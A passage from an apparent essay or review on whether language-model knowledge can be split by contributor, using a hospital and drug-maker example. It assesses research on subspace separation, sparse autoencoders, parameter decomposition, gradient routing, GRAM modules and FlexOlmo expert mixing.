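| Level of Q | DDI, tanh networks | DDI, softplus networks |
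|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Orthogonal | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Linear | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In softplus networks, neurons were a good guide to the parts. In tanh networks they were useless, and even the best reordering that a search could find scored only 0.08, but rotations and linear maps found a clear separation. Linear maps include all rotations, so their slightly lower score than rotations in softplus networks probably means that the search missed the best map. In the motion and colour networks, only linear maps worked. The same kind of network can therefore look modular or not, depending on a design choice and on how thoroughly someone searches for parts.

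Saha and colleagues used the motion and colour networks to test whether Q was flexible enough to produce separation where none existed. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space exactly as much and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. This is good evidence that the separation already existed in these networks.

An older method, applied to the same networks, found the single direction along which activity best predicts the motion, and another for the colour. Both directions predicted well, explaining about three quarters of the variation, and they were almost perpendicular. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Information can be readable along a direction that the network doesn't depend on. An auditor who can read the drug maker's trial results off some direction in the activations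 may still not have found the part that the model uses.

### Tasks that share computation

The two tasks in the table were the easiest case. Saha and colleagues also tested pairs of tasks that overlap. In one pair, both tasks compare two stimuli, but the second adds a delay between them, so the network has to remember the first stimulus. In the other pair, both tasks compare stimuli, but the second also requires the network to ignore a distracting set. With the best of the linear maps they tried, the index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.

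They reasonably present these failures as evidence that their method doesn't invent modules. But the overlapping pairs are the realistic ones for a federation. The hospital group's knowledge of when the heart medicine becomes dangerous and the drug maker's knowledge of what its compound does to the enzyme both rely on understanding how medicines build up in the blood and leave it. If the network uses one shared computation for this, these results suggest the two bodies of knowledge will not separate cleanly.

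In another control, they tried to separate which exact image a network had received from which digit the image showed. This failed, as it would with any method, because the exact image determines the digit. Similarly, if the trial results imply a general fact about the enzyme, a subspace that holds the results can't exclude that fact.

Neither contributor would have an obvious claim to the residual block, because both tasks needed something in it. Setting the block to zero in the motion and colour networks cut accuracy on both tasks by about 15 percentage points.

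It is less clear what the paper establishes for larger models. According to the abstract, content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, separate "under subspace ablation". But the methods and results describe ablation only for the recurrent networks. For the others, Saha and colleagues tested retrieval instead. They combined 100 photographs with 100 painting styles, took each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace, and measured what proportion had the same style. In the vision model Swin-Base, this proportion was 16 times higher in the style subspace than in the content subspace when Q was linear, 7 times higher when Q was a rotation, and about the same when Q only reordered neurons.

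The language test used models of 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It compared paraphrases of a sentence with sentences with the same grammar but different words, such as "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting" and a matching sentence about dolphins. Linear maps again separated grammar from meaning far better than reordering.

These results show that the two kinds of information sit in different subspaces, but not that removing one subspace would remove one ability and leave the other intact. The motion and colour networks have already shown that the first can be true without the second. The retrieval test also never feeds altered activations back into the model, so it can't detect changes as extreme as the −803 and 803 above. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests of these models as a next step. So far, the double dissociation has been shown only in recurrent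 networks of 256 neurons.

A different test gives language models better marks than vision models. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define when a classifier is decomposable. They divide it into one part per class, each a copy of the original from which a trained mask has removed whole neurons or channels, and set three conditions:

1. On inputs close to a decision boundary, where a small change could flip the classification, the recombined parts may disagree with the original on at most a fraction ε of cases.
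2. The units that any two parts share may be at most a fraction γ of the units they use between them.
3. Each part must be smaller than the original by at least a fraction η.

The first condition focuses on borderline inputs because two models can have the same average accuracy and still disagree there. This suits the doctor's question, since the patient is close to the unsafe level. The second and third conditions rule out parts that are nearly complete copies of the model. Someone has to choose the thresholds, as with Simon's ε.

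Lee and colleagues report that language transformers largely met their definition and that vision models often didn't. This doesn't contradict the vision results above, because masking whole neurons searches for parts at the unit level, where content and style didn't separate either. But the definition covers copying a part out, not removing it. A part that handles its own class when run alone could still contain units that the other parts need, up to the permitted overlap. Meeting the definition would let the drug maker take a working copy of its part elsewhere, but wouldn't show that the hospital group could do without that part.

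### Looking for parts without naming them

All these methods require someone to name the functions in advance and supply examples of each. The drug maker could write thousands of questions about its compound, but it couldn't list every way its trial results might influence an answer. Interpretability researchers have therefore looked for methods that find parts without such a list.

The best-known tool for finding such parts is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on recordings of another model's activations. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Because the dictionary can have far more entries than the activations have dimensions, it can in principle separate features in superposition, and many entries respond to a recognisable concept. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to predict a feed-forward layer's output from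 its input, again with only a few entries at a time, so each entry describes part of the layer's computation as well as part of its contents.

These methods appeal to a federation because engineers could look up the entries that respond to the drug maker's compound and switch them off. But the methods have known faults, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) explains several of them.

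One problem is that a transcoder replaces part of the model with a component of a different form, usually much wider. This component can match the layer's outputs through a different computation, so the entry that engineers switch off may correspond to nothing in the model itself. The replacement also makes the model less accurate. When an autoencoder with 16 million entries replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4, the model performed about as well as one trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

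Another fault is feature splitting. With a larger dictionary, a broad entry tends to break up into several narrow ones. A single entry for the compound might become separate entries for the compound in elderly patients, in liver disease, and in chemistry papers. The number of parts the drug maker has would then depend on the dictionary size an engineer chose. Bushnaq and colleagues confirmed the problem on a small model, where the number of entries in use rose from about 4,000 to about 32,000, almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, also mention splitting, along with absorption, in which a general entry stops responding to cases that a narrower entry has taken over. Someone who switched off the general entry would miss those cases.

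Both papers develop a rival approach, which is an incentive to stress these faults. The direct comparison is also less one-sided than the criticism. Their method reproduced the small model more accurately for a given number of active parts when each method was trained in its usual way, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective.

### Dividing the parameters instead

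The rival approach, parameter decomposition, leaves the model's architecture unchanged and divides its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose work comes largely from the interpretability company Goodfire, write each weight matrix, which turns incoming activations into new ones, as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the activations with a read vector and multiplies a write vector by the result. If the read vector is (1, 1) and the activations are (5, 3), the dot product is 8, so the subcomponent outputs 8 times its write vector.

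The method can handle superposition because it can split a matrix into more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, deleting feature 1's direction from the activations cut the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75. If a weight matrix instead reads the three features with three subcomponents, and engineers remove the first, the second still reads feature 2 at exactly 1, because the activations haven't changed. But other matrices may also read feature 1, and engineers would have to find the subcomponents that do so as well.

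There are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum, so Bushnaq and colleagues impose four requirements:

1. The subcomponents must be faithful to the parameters, meaning that they add up to the original weights. A leftover matrix absorbs any difference, and training keeps it small.
2. They must be minimal. As few of them as possible should matter for any one input.
3. They must be mechanistically faithful. Any selection that includes the ones that matter for an input should give the same output as the full model.
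4. They must be simple. Otherwise the whole model could count as one part. Being of rank one is part of this, and an extra penalty on subcomponents that matter very often encourages training to break up those that combine several jobs.

To work out which subcomponents matter, they train a second neural network to predict an importance between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. A subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay fully on. One with importance 0 can be set to any strength from off to fully on, and the output should barely change. Training pushes the importances down while penalising any change in the model's output.

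The third requirement is the strictest. Suppose one subcomponent adds 10 points to an answer and another subtracts 10. Switching both off changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant in a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together. But switching off only one changes the answer by 10 points, so both must count as important if every combination has to work.

The requirement also rules out a trivial solution in which each sentence in the training data has its own component, which reproduces the model's output for that sentence and nothing else. Such components would match the model's outputs perfectly without describing the model. This solution fails once the components for other sentences may be switched on too, because they interfere.

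Nobody can check every combination of thousands of subcomponents. An earlier version of the method checked random combinations, but a random sample will rarely contain the few that change the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the settings of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents that change the output most. They then train the decomposition against those settings.

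This is close to what a federation would need, because the hospital group, the drug maker and any later members would each decide when to switch off their own parts, and the remaining parts would have to work under every combination of those decisions. It also addresses the problem that self-repair and counterweights cause for auditors who remove one component at a time.

### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

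Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the model in the self-repair experiments. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 were used. On average, 205 mattered for any one token. When they varied the number allowed by a factor of eight, the number used barely changed, so feature splitting doesn't seem to affect the method.

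Many subcomponents have a function that a person can describe. One responds to the word "it", another to coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or"), and another to words about position in time. In the attention layers, most subcomponents are spread across several heads. Several heads attend to the previous token, for instance, and a single pair of subcomponents produces much of that behaviour in all of them. An authority that claimed one head would therefore get only parts of several functions.

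The subcomponents also work together in large numbers. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents in the later layers cuts this to 0.046, and the probability moves to other closing marks such as ")". A search without the adversary found 14 subcomponents that seemed to explain the prediction, but the explanation failed when the adversary could switch on others. The model also predicts a closing bracket, less confidently, straight after "u", and an explanation of that prediction that holds up against the adversary needs 162 subcomponents. A more complex inference, such as working out that a heart medicine will build up, probably takes many more.

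The decomposition is only roughly faithful. With only the subcomponents that matter switched on, the model performs like one trained with 8% to 12% of the original's computing budget. With random settings for the rest, the figure is 27%. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how far the adversary could push the output from the original, using a divergence that is 0 when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A long enough search can therefore find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that wreck the output.

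They suggest asking only for robustness to the ablations that people will perform in practice, rather than perfect robustness. In one theoretical case, an adversary can add up many tiny interferences between unused parts and so reject a decomposition that most people would call correct. This weaker standard is sensible for research, but harder to accept in a federation, where a member might have a reason to look for the damaging combination.

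They also edited the model by hand. Six subcomponents in one matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers changed the write direction of one of them to strongly favour the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit but disturbed text in general more, while one trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. They call the task cherry-picked because they chose it after noticing that the model had subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that changing a discovered part can change the model's behaviour as intended, but not yet that this is more precise than ordinary training.

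Christensen and Smith come closer to the drug maker's case. They applied the earlier, random version of the method to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, which stated that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found three subcomponents that responded to the athletes' names, two for Bryant and one for Woods. All were in the first feed-forward layer, earlier than previous work had placed such facts. Suppressing an athlete's subcomponents sharply lowered the probability of his sport and had much less effect on the other sentence.

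But the altered model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The edit had removed the step from athlete to sport but left the step from sport to athlete. Similarly, a model that no longer answered questions about what the drug maker's compound does might still name the compound when a rival asks which new drugs slow the enzyme. The result also rests on very little text. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers only a few examples, it can use the idle parameters to build computation that the original model never performed, and they added a training penalty to discourage this.

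### Discovered parts and the three conditions

To govern a part of a network separately, somebody must first be able to identify it, and the evidence that this is possible is fairly good. In small recurrent networks, a learned map can find two functions that share little if a person can name them. Parameter decomposition finds parts that nobody named in advance, but it relies on a second neural network to detect when each part is in use, and that network is no easier to inspect than the original.

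However, these methods divide a model by function, not by contributor. Suppose a subcomponent responds to drugs that slow the liver enzyme. Published chemistry, the hospital group's records and the trial results may all have shaped it, and none of the methods can measure how much each contributed. The subcomponent covers the drug maker's subject, but it doesn't hold only the drug maker's contribution, so a rule that switched it off would also remove public knowledge.

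Researchers have shown separability, the second condition, for some parts of small networks. The strongest case is the double dissociation in recurrent networks, which disappears when the tasks share computation. In language models, the evidence is retrieval tests, one chosen edit, two facts about athletes, and a decomposition that fails under a determined search. Together, these results refute the strict whole-network view that no function can be switched off without disturbing the rest, but they don't justify promising the hospital group that its answers about heart medicines would survive the drug maker's withdrawal.

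Discovering separable parts does not help meet the third condition, an authority whose rules someone can enforce. Whoever holds the weights learns the map, runs the ablation and can reverse it, since Q has an inverse and the subcomponents add up to the original matrix. If the hospital group holds the model, the drug maker has to trust the group to keep the part switched off. To check, the drug maker would need access to the weights and activations, which would also expose the hospital group's knowledge.

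## The view that separable parts must be built in during training

Researchers who search a finished network for parts can find only those that training happened to produce. Others prefer to choose the parts first and train the network to keep them separate. They control only which data can change which parameters, so they don't need to understand how the network computes an answer. If engineers let only the drug maker's data change a certain set of parameters, they know whose contribution those parameters hold, which a search for existing parts leaves open.

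### Gradient routing

After each prediction (the forward pass), the training software works backwards from the error to calculate a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The software uses these gradients to adjust the parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to block some of these adjustments depending on the training example.

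Suppose a layer adds the outputs of a core and a module. Each multiplies an input of 1 by its single parameter, which is 2 for the core and 0 for the module, so the layer gives 2. For an example from the drug maker's data, the correct output is 3. Both parameters have the same gradient, because both feed the same sum. If the software moves each by half of the error, both rise by 0.5 and the layer gives 3. But if engineers later delete the module, the core still gives 2.5, so half of the change remains. With gradient routing, only the module's parameter moves. If it moves by half of the remaining error at each step, it goes to 0.5, then 0.75, and on toward 1. Deleting the module then returns the layer to exactly 2.

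In the general method, each connection from a point v in the network to a later point u has a weight α that the engineers set for each training example:

∂L/∂v = Σ_u α_vu · (∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v)

L is the error. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the connection, and values in between weaken it. The α values apply only to the backward calculation, so every prediction still uses both the core and the module.

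In the simplest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. The decoder could rebuild 5 to 9 but drew almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation is hard to achieve, because a network trained on only one group of digits also encoded the other group well.

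More surprisingly, routing also affected data that nobody had routed. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues restricted training at positions where the next word was "California", so that it changed only what the model wrote into one dimension of the residual stream. After training, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also lined up with that dimension. They call this effect absorption. Their explanation is that routed examples create a feature in the chosen region, which then helps to predict related text. This reduces the errors on that text, so training does less to build the same feature elsewhere.

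Absorption is useful when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, because nobody can label every dangerous document. It is less clearly useful in a federation. The drug maker's part might absorb public knowledge about other drugs that slow the same enzyme, and the model would then lose that knowledge if the drug maker withdrew.

The paper's largest language model, with 700 million parameters, had another problem. The researchers routed 20 words about virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons did more damage outside the target than inside it, raising the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) by 1.94 on ordinary web text and 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on web text to repair it, and for 20 steps on two of the hazardous texts to see how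 easily the knowledge came back. The damage became selective only after this training, when the loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. A part that needs repairs after each removal is not yet separable in the sense that the hospital group needs.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this problem by also training the rest of the model to work without the part. On data that clearly belonged to the part, they updated only the part's parameters. On data that clearly did not, they switched the part off during the forward pass. They trained normally on the remaining data.

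They used this method to isolate biology in one part of a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. The part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. After deleting it, they compared the model with models trained without the biology articles. At any given level of general knowledge, the model with the deleted part was worse at biology than those models, probably because they had still learned some biology from articles on other subjects. The method required about 5% more computing.

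### Modules that can be switched off separately

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this to several parts that engineers can switch on in any combination. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Alex Cloud is an author of all three papers, so they aren't fully independent of one another. GRAM puts several small modules next to a large core in each feed-forward step, and the output of the step is

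h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

Here h_in is the input vector, E₁ is the core, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. In the invented case, E₂ could learn from the hospital group's records and E₃ from the trial results. The doctor would get the settings (1, 1, 1), the insurer (1, 0, 1) and the rival drug company (1, 1, 0).

The kind of data in a batch (the group of examples the model processes before an update) determines what happens during training:

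| Training data | Active in the forward pass | What the batch updates |
|---|---|---|
| Core data | The core, and sometimes one random module | Everything active |
| Data for module i | The core and module i | Module i always, the core sometimes |
| Unlabelled data | The core and all modules | Everything |

"The core" means all the parameters outside the modules, including the attention steps. Two probabilities set how often "sometimes" is. One, p_cr, is the probability that a random module is active during training on core data. If p_cr is 0, the core performs worse when a module is on, because the two were never trained together on core data. If it is 1, the core comes to depend on the modules and performs badly without them.

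The other, p_as, is how often a module's data also update the core. In the larger experiments it was 0.5, so half of the drug maker's batches would also change parameters that everyone uses. Switching off the drug maker's module would not undo those changes.

### Compute ratio

The same difference in loss can be large for one subject and small for another, so Roland and colleagues convert losses into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. They fit the curve loss = A(s + s₀)^−α, where s is the number of training steps, and read it backwards to find the step at which the ordinary model had the loss in question:

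compute ratio = steps that match the tested model's loss / steps that match the ordinary model's final loss

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps. If the model with the drug maker's module switched off predicts text about the compound as well as the ordinary model did after 60,000 steps, its compute ratio is 0.60. The ratio should be near 1 for knowledge the model is meant to keep and low for knowledge it is meant to lose.

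This doesn't mean that the model keeps 60% of the knowledge, because loss falls slowly late in training. If α were 0.1, for example, a loss only 5% above the ordinary model's would give a ratio of about 0.61. The ratio also won't reach 0 in practice, because general knowledge of language helps with every subject. The fairest comparison is therefore with filtering, which means training a separate model without the data in question.

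### Four story topics, then four sensitive subjects

The first GRAM experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics each had their own module, and the other 44 belonged to the core. The table gives average compute ratios, including those from a test in which the researchers briefly retrained each model on the topics it was supposed to lack.

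| Method | Core topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A single GRAM model came close to matching five separately trained filtered models. Switching off one of its modules changes the stories it writes. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the module for alien encounters on, he finds a small alien in his yard. When that module is off, the story is still coherent, but he sees tiny robots working in the fields instead.

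MaxEnt, an unlearning method, tries to remove knowledge after training by teaching the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics. Brief retraining brought almost everything back, so MaxEnt had hidden the topics more than it had removed them. GRAM's ratio rose only about as much as that of the filtered models, which had nothing to recover. Shilov and colleagues found a similar gap. Their Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to reach the level of an ordinary model, while a model treated with a different unlearning method needed 13 million.

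Even a method that works as well as filtering may not achieve much. *DETER* (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to match the loss of an unfiltered one. The drug maker has some protection that a developer who removes public medical knowledge does not, because a rival wouldn't have the unpublished trial results. By retraining the model on published papers, the rival could only bring back whatever traces of those results remained in the core.

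DEMix, an earlier design by Gururangan and colleagues, gives each subject its own expert in each layer but has no large core that is always active. Each expert must therefore learn ordinary language from its own data, and the small experts had too little. Cloud and colleagues found another weakness when they labelled only some of the forest stories in DEMix's training data. Deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories, because the general expert had learned from all the unlabelled ones. The two experts never worked together, so the forest expert could not absorb anything from those stories.

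The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and real text. The core learned from 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, general scientific papers and computer code. Four modules each learned from 40 million tokens on a separate subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again closely matched five filtered models, using a fifth of the compute needed to train them.

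Four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations. The model performed about as well on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four active. A competing method freezes a finished core and then trains a small add-on for each subject. It did about as well with one add-on on, but got worse in every subject with all of them on.

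This result is encouraging for the doctor's question, which needs two modules at once, because it shows that the modules don't interfere with each other. But it leaves open whether the model can combine knowledge from two modules. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text on each subject separately, and a virology paper doesn't need the nuclear physics module.

Roland and colleagues also tried settings between on and off. As they raised one module's weight from 0 to 1, performance rose steadily on its subject and stayed flat on the core subjects. A contributor could in principle offer partial access, though no one has shown what a half-enabled module would reveal about a specific fact.

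### Missing labels and larger models

Real training data are rarely fully labelled, so Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data and trained a smaller, 400-million-parameter model. Filtering had to treat unlabelled text as core text, so the filtered model learned the unwanted subjects anyway, with a compute ratio of 0.85. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, probably because of absorption, though Roland and colleagues say they haven't confirmed this. GRAM's core ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 against filtering's 0.99.

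Shilov and colleagues measured absorption more directly by teaching a model English and Spanish and trying to confine the Spanish to one part. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted that part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

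This measure is useful to contributors because it estimates how much of their data's influence would remain if they withdrew it. But it is an average, and a leak of less than 1% could still harm the drug maker if it included a sentence giving the dose at which the compound becomes toxic.

GRAM also stayed close to filtering at all seven model sizes that Roland and colleagues trained, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with proportionally more data for larger models. With both methods, larger models fell further behind on the removed subjects. This may be because a small model improves on virology mostly by learning language in general, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its remaining progress depends on virology texts.

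This evidence has gaps. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM performed unexpectedly well on the subject it was supposed to keep, which the researchers attributed to a change in how they combined gradients. Commercial models are far larger, and developers also train them to follow instructions after they have learned from text. Nobody knows whether that later training would leave the modules separate. All the scores come from loss, which tends to predict task performance but doesn't measure it.

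### Entangled capabilities

The most serious limitation is that some capabilities are entangled. They rely on the same knowledge or machinery, so removing one damages the other. Roland and colleagues say that when an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, clean separation may be impossible with any method. Cloud and colleagues expect gradient routing to give a better trade-off between removing one capability and keeping the other, but they don't claim that it avoids the trade-off.

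This trade-off appeared when Roland and colleagues varied p_as, the setting that controls how often module data update the core. Raising it from 0 to 1 in the story model improved the core ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 and the ratio for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04. But the ratio for removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, and reached 0.97 after retraining. Letting the core learn more from the modules' data improved the model but made the switches less effective.

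The model might learn something general from the trial results about how the liver clears medicines. If p_as is 0, that knowledge stays in the drug maker's module, and the hospital group loses it whenever the module is off. If p_as is 1, the core can learn it too, and the drug maker can't take it back. The right setting depends on how much of what the model learns from their data the contributors agree to share.

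The four sensitive subjects were also an easier test than the case of the two contributors. Virology and Lisp have little in common, whereas the hospital group's records and the trial results are both about medicines in the body. The Wikipedia experiment came closer to that case because it also measured performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment after biology was removed. Even the model that lost only the biology articles did worse on these neighbouring subjects than a model trained on everything.

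### Experts trained by their owners

With GRAM, somebody has to hold all the data, or at least send every batch through one model, so the drug maker would have to give its trial results to whoever runs the training. *FlexOlmo*, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, removes that requirement. It starts with a public 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text.

Each data owner then works alone:

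1. It takes the public model and makes a copy of its feed-forward steps. The copy will become the owner's expert.
2. It freezes the original feed-forward steps and the attention steps, so its data can't change them.
3. It trains the copy on its own data, with the frozen original also contributing to each prediction.
4. It sends the trained expert to be combined with the others, and keeps the data.

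The frozen public model is a common reference point, so experts that have each learned to work with it can also work with each other, even though they were never trained together. In a test with four experts, the average score across 24 tasks was 46.7 with this step and 38.8 without it. The public model alone scored 36.9.

The router, which decides which experts handle each token, would normally have to learn from everybody's data at once. *FlexOlmo* splits it into one row per expert. Each owner makes its row by averaging vectors that represent a sample of its documents, and adjusts it while training its expert. An expert's score is the dot product of its row with the incoming vector x. The router picks the experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs:

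y = Σ softmax(r(x)_i) M_i(x)

M_i is expert i, r(x)_i is its score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose that, at one layer, the drug maker's expert scores 2, the hospital group's scores 1 and the public expert scores 0. Their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the drug maker withdraws, engineers delete its expert and its row, and the shares become 0.73 for the hospital group and 0.27 for the public expert. The engineers don't need to retrain anything, and the hospital group's parameters don't change, but its expert's share for this token triples.

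During training, each expert competes for tokens only with the public model, not with the other experts. *FlexOlmo* therefore subtracts a small amount from every private expert's score, so the router prefers an expert only if that expert is clearly more relevant than the public model.

Deleting the drug maker's expert gives a stronger guarantee than switching off a GRAM module that shares its updates with the core, because no other expert has learned from the drug maker's data. A possible exception is an optional step in which engineers tune the router after combining the experts, using public documents that resemble each owner's private ones. After an owner leaves, the other experts' tuned rows might keep a faint trace of the choice of documents. Skipping this step lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

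### What the combined model can do

The full model had one public expert and seven private ones. It had 37 billion parameters in total and used four experts, or about 20 billion parameters, at a time. The simulated private data consisted of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. On 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4 and the combined model averaged 52.4. The researchers describe the improvement as 41%, but these averages give about 24%. The largest gains were in mathematics (from 8.2 to 48.5) and code (from 1.1 to 17.2), where the public model was very weak.

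The gains on general tasks are more relevant to federated thinking, because the experts combined scored higher than any of them did alone. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.7 and the best private expert 64.7, but the combined model scored 70.8. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, the best single expert scored 56.5 and the combined model 60.4.

The combination happens inside the network. The router chooses experts separately for every token and at every layer, and the researchers found different sets of experts active at different layers. Coarser ways to combine experts did worse in the four-expert test:

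- Sending each whole question to one expert gave an average score of 40.8 at best.
- Letting complete models each predict the next token and averaging their predictions gave 43.4.
- Mixing experts at every layer and token gave 47.8.

Part of this difference may come from *FlexOlmo* training its experts to cooperate, which the other methods did not do. Some of the gain on general tests could also arise more simply, if the mathematics expert helped with some questions and the educational expert with others, without any single question needing both. None of these tests was designed to require private facts from two owners, as the doctor's question does.

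The disadvantage of keeping the data apart was moderate. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 in the four-expert comparison, but it used twice as much computing as *FlexOlmo*. With the same amount of computing, it averaged 46.3.

The researchers also removed the news expert, which made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its scores on unrelated tasks. The drug maker would want this behaviour, but it's only half of a double dissociation, because the paper doesn't report the reverse case for a closely related expert. A test with two medical experts would be needed to show whether deleting one spares the other.

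An expert can reveal some of the text it was trained on, even if the owner never shares the documents. The researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and checked whether they could continue the text almost word for word. The public model did so for 0.1% of the documents, a model trained only on the mathematics data for 1.6%, and the combined model for 0.7%. These rates are low, but a drug maker might not accept them for trial results. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data train with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the parameters.

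### Attribution-based control

OpenMined, the non-profit that described the bundling problem, calls what the contributors want attribution-based control. It argues for this in a position paper, *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*. The people who use a model should be able to choose which data sources its answer relies on, and the contributors should be able to choose which answers their data supports. The doctor could then ask for an answer based only on hospital records and unpublished trials, and the drug maker could support that answer but refuse to support the rival's.

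According to OpenMined, ordinary training prevents this through the addition problem and the copy problem. The addition problem is that training adds together adjustments from millions of examples, so the source of each adjustment is lost. The same happens when federated learning averages parameters. The copy problem is that anyone who receives a copy of data or a model can use it without asking again.

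OpenMined's remedy for the addition problem is concatenation, which means placing numbers side by side instead of adding them, so that 1 and 6 stay visible and don't become 7. It concedes that some knowledge should still be blended. Nobody owns English grammar or arithmetic, and a model needs to learn such things from everyone. Facts that come from few sources could stay apart. The proposal rests on three hypotheses that OpenMined says still need testing:

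1. Privacy techniques can separate common knowledge from knowledge that is specific to a source.
2. Engineers can divide the specific knowledge further, with one section per source.
3. The model can combine sections from different sources efficiently.

OpenMined mentions *FlexOlmo* among the designs that could help, and its results are good evidence for the second and third, at least for sources on different subjects. They don't test the first, because *FlexOlmo* trains the common part on public data. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* also claims that many of AI's risks, including loss of control, come down to the overuse of addition and copying, but the experiments on modules don't support a claim that broad.

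The two modular designs solve the addition problem only for parameters. GRAM (if p_as is 0) and *FlexOlmo* store what the model learned from each owner's data in separate parameters, but their equations show that both add the modules' outputs in every layer. Once the drug maker's expert and the hospital group's expert have added their outputs to the residual stream, the next layer receives a single vector. The hospital group's expert at layer 20 therefore works on numbers that the drug maker's expert already changed at layer 10. Engineers can run the model again without the drug maker's expert and compare the answers, but they can't tell from the vector what each expert contributed.

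*FlexOlmo* also leaves the copy problem unsolved. The drug maker keeps its trial results but hands over its expert, and whoever holds the combined model can keep that expert even after the drug maker asks them to delete it. OpenMined would avoid this by leaving each source on its owner's computers and asking for its contribution each time.

That would be awkward for a model that mixes experts at every layer. The public model in *FlexOlmo* has 32 layers, so an answer of 300 tokens could require up to 9,600 requests to the drug maker's computers. Each request would also send the drug maker a vector that might contain information from the hospital group's expert. Mixing at every layer helps the experts reason together, but it also makes it hard for each owner to keep its expert on its own computers.

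## The view that thinking should be divided outside the network

When experts mix at every layer, one answer can take thousands of exchanges between the owners' computers, and each exchange sends a vector that nobody can read. Some researchers would rather leave the network as it is and divide the work among calls to it. A call is one run of a model, from the text it receives (its context) to the text it returns. Activations don't carry over between calls, so one call can affect the next only through text passed between them. People can read that text, block it, or put it under somebody's authority without understanding the network's internals.

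### Factored cognition

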